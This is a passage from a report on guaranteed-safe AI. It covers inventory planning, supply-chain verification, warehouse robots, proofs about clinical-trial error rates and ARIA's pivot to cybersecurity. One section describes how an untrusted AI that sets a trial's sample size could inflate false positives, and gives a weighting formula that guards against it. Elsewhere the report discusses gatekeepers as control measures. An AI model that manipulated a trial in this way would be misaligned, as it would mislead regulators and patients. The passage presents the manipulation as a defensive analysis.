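*Multi-period Newsvendor Model* (2026) tests the effect of planning for the wrong demand distribution. It compares a conventional safety-stock rule with three optimisation models on one product, using six pairs of assumed and true distributions. The third model's average profit was within 2 per cent of the conventional rule's in all six cases and higher in four. In one of those four, its average profit was 248,234 against 244,060, with average stock of 2,234 units instead of 4,195. The first two models held only about 1,500 units in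 that case and earned 9 to 10 per cent less than the conventional rule. When demand was really uniform, their profits had a standard deviation of about 14,000 instead of less than 800. A company can therefore sometimes hold much less stock with little loss of profit, but these are average results and don't put an upper limit on the risk of a shortage.

### Guarantees from past forecasting errors

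A company with good records can replace assumptions about the distribution of demand with data. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, do this with conformal prediction, the method behind GridFM's error bounds. They use a forecasting model's past errors to decide how large an error the stock plan should allow for. In tests on large-scale data from an online grocer, with deep-learning demand forecasts, the method made plans more reliable and reduced operating costs compared with other methods.

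The same increase in reliability takes more extra stock as errors of the relevant size become rarer. With the wholesaler's original normal distribution, raising the chance of having enough stock from 90 to 90.5 per cent takes less than one extra pack, but raising it from 99 to 99.5 per cent takes five.

As in the grid, the method's guarantee depends on the next case being exchangeable with the past ones. To guarantee 99 per cent without further assumptions, a planner also needs at least 99 past errors, or almost two years of weekly data. A 99.9 per cent guarantee requires 999, or about 19 years. Few companies have sold the same product to the same kind of customers for that long, so the data needed for a very strong guarantee are likely to be out of date.

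### Shortages in a pandemic

In early 2020, shoppers in many countries stocked up on the same goods in the same few weeks. If the wholesaler's customers all buy two packs instead of one, demand rises from 100 to 200, five standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, the chance of this is about three in ten million. Cantelli's inequality gives an upper bound of 3.8 per cent. The wholesaler runs out if it stocked 147 packs, but has 99 left if it stocked 299.

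The warehouse that supplies ten shops does even worse. It holds 1,160 packs because its planner assumed that no more than two shops would be unusually busy at once, but now all ten want 200 packs each, or 2,000 in total. Planning for unrelated peaks keeps costs down because customers' choices normally average out, as Ammann requires of a suitable domain, but they don't average out in a panic.

The error also spreads up the chain. A wholesaler that takes 200 to be the new average will want 247 packs in stock, and because its shelves are empty, it orders all 247 instead of the usual 100. The manufacturer receives about two and a half times its normal orders, although patients are taking no more of the medicine than usual. In the next period, customers have full cupboards, so demand may fall almost to zero. A planner who expected each period's demand to match the last, as Leng and colleagues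 assume, would have been wrong about both the rise and the fall.

Suppliers can fail together too. If two suppliers each have a 2 per cent chance of failing in a given year, independently of each other, both will fail in the same year about once in 2,500 years. If half of each supplier's failures come from a factory that supplies both with an ingredient, both will fail about once in 100 years. The post for Ink & Switch imagines a surge in demand for vaccines that coincides with labour shortages at a factory and too little refrigerated transport. Vilkinsons, like Dalrymple after the Iberian blackout, sees such combinations as a reason to prefer proof to testing, but here too somebody has to put the combination into the model first.

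Competitors are harder to model. Suppose two drug companies each have a gatekeeper, and each gatekeeper verifies that the same backup supplier can make 100 extra packs. When their usual supplier fails, both companies order 100, but the backup can make only 100 in total. Each proof was valid under a model in which nobody else wanted the capacity. A company could pay the backup supplier to reserve capacity, so that its proof relies on a contract rather than a guess, but suppliers sometimes break contracts.

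During a panic, a runtime monitor would quickly detect the jump in sales, but a backup controller could only ration the medicine that is left. A limit of one pack per customer would bound demand again, and the gatekeeper could guarantee that it keeps the last 30 packs for hospitals, because it controls what leaves the warehouse. However, the hospitals may need 40 packs, and a proof about the gatekeeper's own actions cannot rule that out.

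### The SAILS project

SAILS (Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management) is ARIA's attempt to apply its method to pharmaceutical supply. HASH leads the project with computer scientists at Oxford. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* describes the work from 2025. The team conducted more than 100 interviews with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 companies. It built a library of the companies' processes, translated them into mathematical models, and generated synthetic data so that people could develop prototypes without seeing company secrets. It also described six possible uses, from keeping shipments cold to planning factory capacity up to ten years ahead.

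According to HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025), the partners set out to model processes that included sizing safety stocks and handling temperature excursions, when a product gets too warm or too cold. An important tool is the Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. A token might represent a batch of vaccine, and the places might be "in transit", "awaiting assessment", "approved" and "delivered". In HASH's extended nets, a token can also carry properties that change continuously, such as temperature and remaining shelf life.

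For a vaccine that must stay between 2 and 8°C, one of HASH's requirements is that the system never delivers a batch that has failed or still needs assessment after leaving that range. The Petri net could move a batch to "awaiting assessment" after any reading outside the range, and allow only "approved" batches to move to "delivered". A program can then check every state the net can reach and prove that the requirement holds. The proof holds regardless of weather or traffic, but it assumes that the thermometer is accurate.

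HASH also requires that the system never recommend an action that increases the risk of an excursion. To check a change of route against this requirement, the verifier needs estimates of delays, outdoor temperatures and how well the packaging insulates. A third requirement is that the system always detect excursions correctly, which no proof about software can establish because a sensor can fail. HASH accepts that the system could offer only probability estimates for capacity planning. Some requirements across the six uses are therefore almost pure bookkeeping, while others depend on forecasts, and a certificate for the whole system would be only as reliable as those forecasts.

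The project has not yet shown a gain over the existing baseline. HASH quotes estimates that Europe wastes €4 billion of vaccines a year in refrigerated transport and storage, and that temperature excursions cost the global pharmaceutical industry more than $35 billion. These figures support the claim that the problem is worth billions, which was one of ARIA's criteria, but they don't show that a gatekeeper would solve it. ARIA says the team "identified and validated" the most promising applications, but HASH's own account leaves the validation of feasibility, safety and impact to pilots with multinational firms in 2026. In June 2026, Vilkinsons said in ARIA's *HASH* (2026) that progress over the next year would mean moving from technical foundations into real-world applications.

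The interviews still showed how little of the world model companies have written down. Planning systems often contain production rates, yields and transport times that differ considerably from the real ones. Experts correct for these errors by hand, as they do for the distortion that COVID left in demand forecasts. Many of their rules exist only in their heads, including when they may bend a rule. Vilkinsons told ARIA that a process that appears to have 10 steps may have 50, with 20 branches. So companies often have poor models even of the part of a supply chain that they could model exactly.

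Some of the missing information belongs to other companies. HASH found that suppliers may be unable or unwilling to share data for contractual, technical or commercial reasons. NERC could order plant owners to report their settings, but a drug company cannot order its suppliers' suppliers to share data.

One finding that does favour a gatekeeper is that users who can't see how an AI system reached an answer often redo the analysis themselves, even when the system makes few errors, so it saves them no work. A certificate that a small program can check might let them stop repeating the analysis, at least for rules that don't depend on forecasts. HASH sells software for this kind of modelling and has an interest in the outcome, but the complaint is believable, since people are reluctant to release a doubtful batch of medicine just because a program approved it.

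### Robots in a fenced warehouse

A fenced warehouse has almost none of these difficulties. The operator owns every robot, knows the floor plan and assigns every task, and customers can't walk in. The main safety requirement, that no two robots occupy the same place at the same time, is also simple.

A planning program gives each robot a route and a timetable that avoid collisions, but robots run late. If robot A should cross a junction before robot B but stops for an obstacle, both may reach it at the same time. *Receding Horizon Re-ordering of Multi-Agent Execution Schedules* (Berndt, van Duijkeren and colleagues, 2023) describes a remedy called an action dependency graph, which keeps the order of the timetable but discards the times. Wherever two routes share a location, the graph requires the second robot to wait until the first has reported leaving before it enters.

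The proof first shows that robots never collide, because they can collide only at a location they share, and every shared location has such a rule. It then shows that they never deadlock, provided the rules don't form a loop in which A waits for B, B for C and C for A. Without a loop, at least one robot can always move without waiting for another, until all have arrived. Planners can usually avoid loops if the floor has more locations than robots.

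The proof needs no estimate of how long anything takes. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) notes that execution stays safe however long a robot is delayed, as long as the delay eventually ends. This sound over-approximation includes every possible travel time, but it is still useful because a robot can stop and wait when conditions are uncertain. The wholesaler cannot wait, because patients need their medicine even when a delivery is late.

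Waiting slows the fleet, because robots may queue behind one that has stopped for a long time. Berndt and colleagues therefore let an optimisation program change the order in which robots cross junctions while they are moving, but only in ways that create no loops. In simulations with large delays, this reduced average journey times by up to 25 per cent compared with existing methods, while keeping the guarantee.

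The theorem assumes that each vehicle can avoid people and other obstacles by itself. This is a modest assumption for robots inside a fence, but a much bigger one for robots such as Amazon's Proteus, which moves among employees in open areas. The proof also assumes robots report their positions correctly and don't drop their loads.

Learned systems can work inside such rules. In *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to rank robots by priority. A conventional program then plans their routes one at a time in that order, treating robots that already have routes as moving obstacles. If it can't find a route for a robot, a repair step makes robots wait wherever they would otherwise collide. Even if the network chooses a bad order, it therefore can't cause a collision within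 the planned period.

In simulated warehouses, the fleet completed 25 per cent more tasks on average than with random priorities. The guarantee is weaker than that of Berndt and colleagues, because the repair step doesn't ensure that robots make progress. If four robots form a ring and each wants the next one's place, they could wait forever without colliding. Zheng and colleagues found such deadlocks uncommon, but they can be expensive. MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* says that congestion may force a company to shut a whole warehouse for hours. The model also assumes that all robots move in step, which real robots don't. The MIT News article describes the system as far from real-world deployment. Symbotic, a warehouse automation company, paid for the research and employs two of the researchers.

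### Amazon's DeepFleet

Amazon's DeepFleet is the best-known learned system for warehouse robots. Amazon announced it in 2025 and said it would improve the fleet's travel time by 10 per cent. The company did not explain how it measured this. Joey Durham of Amazon (Durham, 2025, in *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets*) says that DeepFleet can already help assign tasks and route robots around likely congestion, but that "we still have a lot to figure out".

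*DeepFleet* (2025), the technical paper, tests how well four models predict where robots will go. Amazon trained the most accurate overall on about five million robot-hours of data. It then had the models predict the next 60 seconds of movement on seven warehouse floors that they had not seen in training. The best model's predicted paths were an average of 8.68 metres from the real ones, even after adjusting for differences in timing. Its estimate of the share of time robots lose to congestion was off by only 3.4 per cent.

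An error of nearly nine metres would be disastrous in a system that prevents collisions but matters much less in one that advises on traffic. In the paper's simulations with this model, a robot has to reserve the locations it will pass through, and it waits if another robot has already reserved one of them. According to the paper, a controller settles conflicts between robots in the real warehouses. Amazon has published no proof for that controller, but the arrangement resembles a gatekeeper.

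A company could therefore combine DeepFleet with guaranteed safety, using its forecasts to choose tasks and routes and a dependency graph to control which robots enter each junction. The graph might make robots wait longer than Amazon's present rules do, which could reduce the 10 per cent gain. Nobody outside Amazon can calculate the extra waiting from the published figures.

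## Clinical trial design

A proof that warehouse robots never collide can ignore travel times, because a robot can always wait. Similarly, the designer of a clinical trial can limit how often its statistical procedure will declare a useless drug effective while knowing little about the drug. The guarantee applies to the procedure rather than the drug, because nobody can model the human body well enough to prove that a drug works.

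### Why the biology can stay unknown

Suppose eight patients have the same illness, and a doctor draws lots to decide which four get a drug and which four get a placebo. The four on the drug recover and the other four don't. If the drug does nothing, those four would have recovered anyway, and the draw happened to pick exactly them. There are 70 ways to pick four patients out of eight, so the chance of picking those four is 1 in 70.

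That figure is the same for any illness and any drug, because the only chance event in the calculation is the draw, which the doctor controls. In effect, the world model is a sound over-approximation that allows every possible biology, and the bound is still tight enough to use. The bound assumes that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's recovery, and that whoever judges the recoveries doesn't know who got the drug.

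The probability that a trial declares an ineffective drug effective is its false-positive rate, or Type I error rate. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives the usual limit as 2.5 per cent. That matches a 5 per cent test that counts differences in either direction. Power is the probability that the trial detects an effect of a given size if the drug has one, and designers usually aim for 80 or 90 per cent. A proof about false positives has to show that

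P_θ(R) ≤ α for every θ in H

Here R is the event that the trial declares success, and α is the limit. The symbol θ stands for the unknown facts, such as the recovery rate on placebo, and H contains every θ for which the drug doesn't work.

Even a perfect proof that a trial design limits false positives doesn't give the chance that a drug that passes is useless. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 drugs entering trials work, and that every trial has 80 per cent power and a false-positive rate of 2.5 per cent. Then 80 of the working drugs pass, and so do 22 or 23 of the 900 useless ones. More than a fifth of the drugs that pass are useless, even though no trial's false-positive rate exceeded 2.5 per cent.

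Computers can already check some of these proofs. *StatClaim* (Manathunga, 2026) describes a language for writing trial designs so that the proof checker Lean can verify their error rates. Manathunga tried it on 102 designs that Richard Simon published in 1989 for small trials in which every patient gets the drug, and Lean proved that all of them stay within their stated limits for false positives and power. In one design, doctors treat nine patients and stop the trial if none respond. Otherwise they treat 15 more, and call the drug promising if more than two of the 24 respond. The drug passes 9.3 per cent of the time if the true response rate is 5 per cent, and 90.3 per cent of the time if it is 25 per cent.

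Because these trials have no control group, the proof relies on the assumption that no more than 5 per cent of patients would respond without an effective drug. If a hospital enrols healthier patients, of whom 10 per cent would respond anyway, a useless drug passes about 36 per cent of the time. Randomly assigning some patients to a control group makes this assumption unnecessary.

### Looking at the data five times

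An interim analysis examines a trial's results while the trial is still running. In an adaptive design, researchers use interim analyses to make changes they planned before the trial began, such as stopping early, recruiting more patients or dropping a dose. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) defines the term in roughly this way. It is the American edition of a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules. Stopping early can spare patients an inferior treatment, but each interim analysis is another chance to mistake a random result for a real effect.

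Suppose a company tests a useless drug on 500 patients. It analyses the results after every 100, and claims success as soon as a test is significant at the 5 per cent level. Let Xᵢ be the result from the i-th batch of 100, scaled so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when the drug does nothing. After k batches the test statistic is

Zₖ = (X₁ + … + Xₖ) / √k

Each Zₖ on its own lies beyond ±1.96 in 5 per cent of trials. If the five tests used separate patients, at least one would do so in 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent, of trials. But the later tests reuse the earlier patients, so the results are correlated and the true figure is about 14 per cent. The Pocock boundary, named after the statistician Stuart Pocock, brings this down to 5 per cent by raising the threshold to about ±2.41, which means testing at the 1.6 per cent level at each look.

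| Equally spaced looks | False-positive rate if each look uses 5% | Level at each look that restores 5% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 1.1% |

A cruder remedy is to test at the 1 per cent level at each of the five looks, which keeps the overall chance of a false positive to at most 5 per cent. Manathunga uses this rule for interim analyses because it works however the looks are related. Pocock's 1.6 per cent threshold is less strict but requires more assumptions. The batches must be the same size, patients must respond independently of each other, and the batch averages must be close to normally distributed. The company must also fix the number of looks in advance and accept the result of the last one.

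Researchers can easily treat patients' outcomes as independent when they are not. Suppose a trial assigns whole clinics to the drug or the placebo, with 20 patients in each clinic and a correlation of 0.05 between outcomes at the same clinic. The variance of the result is then 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times what the formula assumes, and even a single test at the 5 per cent level gives a false positive about 16 per cent of the time. *StatClaim* prevents a researcher from counting these patients as independent if the researcher states in the design that clinics were the units of assignment. If the researcher leaves that out, the program can only list independence as an assumption.

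### Between the grid points

A formula gives the false-positive rate of the five-look trial because the trial repeats one decision. A more complex trial might drop weak doses along the way, or use results from one group of patients to refine the estimate for another. Its designers usually estimate the false-positive rate by simulating the whole trial many times with patients for whom the drug does nothing, and counting how often the result meets the criteria for success. ICH suggests that each scenario may need 100,000 simulations or more, which would estimate a rate of 2.5 per cent to within about 0.1 of a percentage point.

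But each scenario fixes the unknown facts at particular values. If the designers simulate placebo recovery rates of 30, 40 and 50 per cent, they can't be certain of the false-positive rate at 45 per cent, which might be higher. ICH concedes in the draft that nobody can simulate every case in which the drug has no benefit, even for the simplest designs.

The worst case can also lie where designers might not think to look. *Guarantees for Comprehensive Simulation Assessment of Statistical Methods* (Yang, Thompson and Sklar, 2022) examines a trial of one drug in four groups of patients, analysed on the assumption that the groups probably respond alike. The false-positive rate was well controlled when the drug failed in all four groups. When it worked in some of them, their good results raised the estimates for the rest, and the upper bound on the false-positive rate reached 60 per cent for some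 combinations. The researchers whose trial inspired this example had simulated scenarios close to the two main peaks in the false-positive rate, but simulating a list of scenarios doesn't establish that the worst one is on it.

Yang and colleagues close the gaps with an inequality that limits how fast the false-positive rate can change. If placebo recovery rates of 40.0 and 40.1 per cent produce almost identical data, no rule that uses only the data can behave very differently under the two. For a result that is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the inequality is

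f(θ + v) ≤ f(θ)^(1 − 1/q) · exp((q − 1)v²/2)

where f is the false-positive rate, v is the distance from the simulated point and q is any number above 1. Suppose the rate at a grid point is 2 per cent. At a distance of 0.05, the best choice of q is about 56, and the bound is 2.3 per cent. At a distance of 0.5, even the best q gives only 7.1 per cent. With a fine enough grid, the simulated points and the bounds around them cover every value in the region, and the designers can tighten the trial's threshold for success until no bound exceeds 2.5 per cent.

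Yang and colleagues did this for a trial with a control group and three treatments, in which the program could drop treatments and select one for a second stage. Their proof covered every combination of response rates between about 27 and 73 per cent. They divided this region into 38.6 million cells, making them smallest where false positives were most likely, and ran 960 billion simulated trials in five days on one graphics processor. In the worst case, one treatment did much worse than the control and the other two did equally well. The final false positive rate was probably about 2.3 per cent, so the proof sacrificed little power.

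The guarantee holds on average over the randomness of the simulations, and only inside the region. If the weakest treatment's response rate falls below 27 per cent, the false-positive rate can rise to about 3.1 per cent. The computation required also grows quickly with the number of unknown rates, and a case with four took nearly a trillion simulated trials.

### Letting an AI change the trial

Some statistical rules protect a trial against whoever makes decisions partway through. Suppose an untrusted AI sees the results at the halfway point and decides how many more patients to recruit. If statisticians then analyse all the patients together in the usual way, the AI can make a false positive more likely, for example by recruiting few new patients after a lucky start and many after an unlucky one. ICH warns that changing the sample size in response to the observed effect can more than double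 the false-positive rate.

The remedy is to calculate a separate score for each half and combine the two with weights chosen in advance:

Z = (Z₁ + Z₂) / √2

If the drug does nothing, Z₂ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 however many new patients the AI asks for, because the AI chose the number before seeing their results. Z therefore exceeds 1.96 in only 2.5 per cent of trials. The proof requires no knowledge of the AI, so the formula can safeguard a trial as a gatekeeper safeguards a grid. The formula wastes some information when the two halves of the trial differ greatly in size. Statisticians have used rules like this since the 1990s, mainly to guard against human discretion.

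Yang and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that their method could calibrate a trial in which a neural network decides who gets which treatment or when to stop. The network would be part of the simulated program, so its reasoning wouldn't matter. But in the real trial it would have to decide from the same kind of data as in the simulations. If it also read doctors' notes, the simulations would no longer cover its behaviour.

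Trial designs produced by AI seem to need checking. *TrialDesignBench* (2026), which tested language models on early dose-finding trials, reports that every model failed to match the expert reference designs and could be confidently wrong. A verifier could catch a false claim about an error rate, but it couldn't catch a dangerous starting dose unless someone had first specified what makes a dose dangerous, which is partly what these early trials are meant to find out.

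### What regulators accept

Regulators have long preferred formulas to simulation. Yang and colleagues cite a 2009 panel discussion in Washington in which panellists repeated the view that no simulation can prove control of false positives. In the FDA's programme for complex designs, regulators asked for more simulations or scenarios in three of five case studies. A proof that covers the scenarios not simulated might spare companies some of those requests, but the regulator would still have to accept the statistical model behind it.

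ICH's June 2025 draft of its E20 guideline supports adaptive designs with reservations. ICH wants companies to limit the number and complexity of changes in trials meant to confirm that a drug works, and it expects extra justification when the false-positive rate rests on simulation. The draft doesn't discuss specific statistical methods, so it leaves open whether a bound between grid points would count. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that drug companies and European industry groups objected to having to justify adaptive designs more thoroughly than ordinary ones. In mid-2026, ICH's assembly finalised a different guideline, on good clinical practice, and scheduled its next meeting for November, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*. Until ICH finalises E20, existing regional rules apply,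 which in the United States means the FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive designs.

The FDA's January 2026 draft guidance covers Bayesian trials, which combine new results with a prior, a probability distribution that sums up earlier knowledge. A company might claim success if, given the data and the prior, the drug is more than 98 per cent likely to work. The FDA describes three ways to justify such a threshold. The company can adjust the threshold in simulations until the false-positive rate is at most 2.5 per cent, which suits complex adaptive designs. It can agree with the agency to treat the 98 per cent as the drug's actual probability of working, which makes sense only if the prior is accurate. Or it can set the threshold by weighing benefits against risks, including the harm of approving a useless drug or rejecting a good one.

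Taking the probability literally gives patients the information they care about, but it makes the prior part of the world model. If the prior is too optimistic, a 98 per cent probability might really be 90, and no calculation would reveal the error. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reads the draft more as a requirement to justify priors and success criteria explicitly than as general permission to use Bayesian methods. The methods are most attractive for rare and childhood diseases, where there are too few patients for a large trial. ICH's members have not fully agreed on the Bayesian section of their own draft.

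### The Lindus Health pilot

ARIA's pilot in this domain began in 2025. Lindus Health (2025), a company that runs clinical trials for drug developers, announced in April that it had received the funding and would work with Nobuko Yoshida's computer science group at Oxford. Lindus Health appears to have led the project, although press coverage sometimes gives the two equal billing. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* lists two projects that Oxford leads, neither of which is on trial design. They are SAGEflex, the power-grid project, and a project led by Yoshida and Dave Parker on AI that manages business processes.

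Lindus Health wanted to build an AI system that recommends best practices to trial designers, with mathematical proofs as a safeguard, and expected it to cut set-up times and costs. The company has not announced any results, and it didn't specify in its announcement of the project what the proofs would be about. This matters because a proof needs an exact definition, which a false-positive rate has and "best practice" lacks. Oxford's business-process project uses probabilistic models of workflows, and similar models could represent the steps of a trial, such as screening, consent and dosing. A program could then prove that no patient gets a dose before a blood test, much as HASH's models can keep an unassessed vaccine batch from leaving the warehouse.

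### What a valid design can still get wrong

Toxicity is the most serious omission. A trial with 300 patients on the drug has a 74 per cent chance of missing a side effect that affects 1 in 1,000 patients. If the trial stops early with only 60 patients on the drug, the chance rises to 94 per cent. A design that is better at detecting benefit can therefore be worse at detecting harm, which is why ICH wants companies to show that an early stop would leave enough safety data.

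The proof also doesn't cover the choice of endpoint, the outcome that the trial measures. A cancer drug may shrink tumours without helping patients live longer. Even the direction of a score can be uncertain. When Manathunga encoded part of AstraZeneca's plan for a lung-disease trial called AERISTO, neither the plan nor the protocol stated whether a higher score on one symptom scale meant better or worse health. The program treated higher scores as better and listed this as an assumption, but if it was wrong, the proof addressed the opposite of the intended question.

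Drop-out can undo the benefit of random assignment. Suppose a useless drug has unpleasant side effects, and half the patients in each group of 300 recover. A fifth of the patients on the drug who don't recover leave the trial because of the side effects, and everyone else stays. Among those who remain, the recovery rate is 150 out of 270 on the drug, or 56 per cent, against 50 per cent on placebo. If the researchers analyse only the patients who stayed, the false-positive rate is about 26 per cent instead of 2.5 per cent. With 1,200 patients per group it is about 76 per cent, because a larger trial measures the false difference more precisely.

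Recruitment determines whom the result applies to. A drug that works in fit 50-year-olds may do little for frail 80-year-olds, who are often absent from trials. News of interim results can also change who enrols. If a trial is resized based on the effect observed so far, anyone who knows the rule can infer the effect from the new size. ICH suggests allowing only a few possible sizes, which limits how much information the size reveals, in much the same way as Ammann's limit on what an AI may communicate.

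A change in the standard of care distorts a randomised trial less than a trial that borrows control patients from earlier studies, because randomisation means the change affects both groups. If 40 per cent of the borrowed patients recovered and 50 per cent would recover with today's care, a useless drug appears to help one patient in ten. A drug that beat the best treatment of 2024 may also be worse than what hospitals use by the time it reaches the market.

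### How much better design can save

Suppose a large trial with one analysis at the end needs 500 patients for 90 per cent power. With five analyses and a Pocock boundary, it needs up to about 600 for the same power. If the drug works as well as hoped, the trial stops after about 340 patients on average, nearly a third fewer than the single-analysis design. If the drug has no effect, the trial uses about 590 on average, because this boundary stops it early only for success.

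Useless drugs are common, so rules that stop a trial for lack of promise may save more. Simon's two-stage design for up to 24 patients uses 14.5 on average when the response rate is 5 per cent. A one-stage trial with the same error limits needs 20, so the two-stage design saves 27 per cent, although both trials are very small.

Reducing the number of patients a trial needs doesn't shorten it proportionally. If patients take a year to show a result and the trial recruits all of them in ten months, an interim analysis comes too late to reduce the number enrolled. ICH also expects a minimum number of patients and length of follow-up to assess safety, particularly for vaccines and long-term treatments. If the final trial takes three of the ten years of development, cutting it by a third saves one year. The other seven years go on laboratory work, earlier trials, manufacturing and review, which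 a better final trial does little to shorten.

Clinical trial design could be improved. Liddicoat, Lenarczyk and colleagues (2025), in *A policy framework for leveraging generative AI to address enduring challenges*, write that more than 40 per cent of trials have flawed protocols. But a flawed protocol may have a good false-positive rate and a badly chosen endpoint. Many trials also end for reasons unrelated to statistics. According to *Aumseqa, Baxfendy, and Boehringer Ingelheim* (2026), an automatically compiled news digest from The Priority Review, a sponsor or business decision is now the stated reason for six in ten industry trials that stopped with a reason given, up from three in ten.

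The existing baseline is also strong, because statisticians have had Pocock's boundary since the 1970s and companies can use it without AI. A guaranteed AI system would have to find complex designs that need fewer patients than standard ones, or get such designs through review faster. Neither *StatClaim* nor the work of Yang and colleagues has yet measured such a saving in a real trial.

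## Why the British programme turned from physical systems to software

ARIA planned to follow its pilots in power grids, medicine supply and clinical trials with a second phase, in which teams would try to use a gatekeeper in practice. It cancelled that phase in 2026 and turned to cybersecurity. The largest attempt to confine guaranteed AI to well-modelled physical domains therefore stopped before anyone tested the whole design in any of them.

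### What ARIA cancelled, and when

*Safeguarded AI* started in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as its director, and ARIA expects it to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA had set aside £18 million, about 30 per cent of the programme's budget, to develop the AI that would write models and proofs. It planned to give the whole sum to one non-profit organisation. Up to five teams were to spend three and a half months writing full proposals.

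None of the applicants won the £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview dated 28 November, Dalrymple recalls telling two colleagues, shortly before applications closed, that he would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed, and ARIA redirected the money to the programme's tools for writing models and checking proofs.

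The physical applications lasted a few months longer. In April 2025 the University of Oxford counted nine teams in the first phase, one fewer than ARIA had planned. ARIA's 2024 call had also promised money for a second phase (£8.4 million in its summary, £8.2 million in its main text), but ARIA withdrew this phase in an undated notice. The notice must come from the first five months of 2026, because it dates the November decision to "late last year" and uses names for the parts of the programme that ARIA replaced in May 2026. Pilots already under way could run to their scheduled end, and ARIA was considering extending a few that had made exceptional progress.

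The programme's leadership changed during the same months. Dalrymple was still director at the time of the November interview, but Ammann, until then the programme's technical specialist, signed the new thesis of May 2026 as director. Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser. ARIA also had a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had once run a well-known American programme on verified software, but Dalrymple was already leaning towards software before she took over.

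On 20 May 2026, ARIA invited proposals for a £20 million cybersecurity effort. It had planned to spend at most £13.8 million across both phases of physical applications. The new effort was also a reversal of the 2024 call, which had set verified software aside because people already saw that it was possible.

### ARIA's reasons

ARIA's main explanation is that AI improved faster than it had forecast. Dalrymple says that every leading model of the previous year was more capable than he had expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, showed the same pattern. He concluded that general-purpose models could soon write formal models and proofs without a dedicated team to train them. That was a good reason to stop paying for specialised AI, but a weaker one for dropping physical applications, because even an AI that excels at proofs can't deduce the voltage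 at which a relay near Granada will disconnect a power plant.

Faster feedback better explains that second decision. Dalrymple expects AI to change society sooner than he once did, so he wants faster results, which software provides. In the cybersecurity projects, each team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team attacks it for a week, and the builders spend another week reviewing the damage and choosing their next target. A grid operator can't let people attack a live grid every eight weeks. A new grid controller might also run for years before a disturbance like the one in Iberia revealed whether its model was right.

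ARIA also says that progress in AI has falsified one of its founding hypotheses, which was that companies might not make AI openly available once it was powerful enough to be dangerous in the wrong hands. If companies had withheld such AI, a gatekeeper would have had an obvious purpose, because a grid operator could have used the AI through it while nobody could chat with the AI directly. If anyone can talk to a dangerous model, a safe way of using it in one industry removes much less of the risk. Open access also weakens Ammann's case for limiting what an AI may communicate, which depends on people having no other way to converse with it.

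The May 2026 thesis adds a political reason. ARIA had hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. It now thinks an international consensus is unlikely to come in time, so it wants to make society more resilient to AI without a gatekeeper. Ammann had made a similar point to Hatfield-Dodds when she said that the strategic value of the approach lay in securing critical infrastructure.

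None of these reasons concerns the quality of physical models. ARIA does not report that the pilots found the models of grids or supply chains too poor to use, or the sound over-approximations too loose. The cancellation is therefore little evidence against restricting provably safe AI to well-modelled domains. It doesn't support the restriction either, because the phase that could have tested it never took place.

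The new thesis, however, ranks systems by how hard they are to model. It moves from systems that change in discrete steps to continuous ones, from deterministic to uncertain ones, and from pure software to systems whose behaviour depends on physics and a random environment. Control of energy, transport and supply chains comes later, once the tools have matured.

For the most uncertain subjects, such as epidemiology, climate and the economy, the thesis suggests that verifiers may have to check models for consistency instead of correctness. That would achieve much less, because a consistent model can still be false. For example, a model in which every influenza patient recovers within an hour can be consistent, but a health ministry that relied on it would wrongly conclude that these patients don't need hospitals.

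ARIA still names grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trial design as areas where organisations could use the tools, and it leaves open whether to hold another call for applications in 2027. But it planned 12 to 15 months for the first pilots, and the programme ends in December 2027. Physical projects that began in mid-2027 would have to be much shorter than those pilots or continue after the programme ended.

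### A program as its own world model

In the physical domains, somebody has to write a description of the cables, customers or patients and then show that the description is right. A program is already a text with an exact meaning, and the verifier can read the same lines that a compiler translates into instructions for the processor. This avoids mismatches like that of the cable whose resistance was 0.05 in the records and 0.06 in the street.

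ARIA cites Heartbleed as an example of a bug that verified software could prevent. The bug worked roughly as follows. A server returns every message it receives, so that users can check that their connection works. Each message begins with a number giving its length. An attacker sends ten characters but gives the length as 60,000. If the program doesn't check that number, it sends back the ten characters followed by 59,990 more from the neighbouring part of its memory, which may contain other people's passwords.

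One extra line fixes the program by discarding any message whose stated length exceeds its real length. The proof then has two cases. If the stated length is too large, the server sends nothing. Otherwise, it sends only characters it received. These cases cover every possible message, including those no tester would think of.

The proof also doesn't depend on a theory of how attackers think. It assumes they can send any characters at all, which is the loosest possible sound over-approximation of their behaviour. In most physical domains, such a loose model would make the guarantee useless. Here it barely weakens the guarantee, because the program decides what to do with each message and can refuse it.

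ARIA makes the general version of this argument in its call. An attack over a network consists of bits sent through wires, and it succeeds by driving a program into a state its designers did not intend. If the designers can specify the acceptable behaviours and prove that the program never departs from them, the attacker has nothing to exploit. A program is a system of symbols, so Dickson's objection that proofs apply only to such systems is weakest here.

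### HACMS, seL4 and 123 libraries

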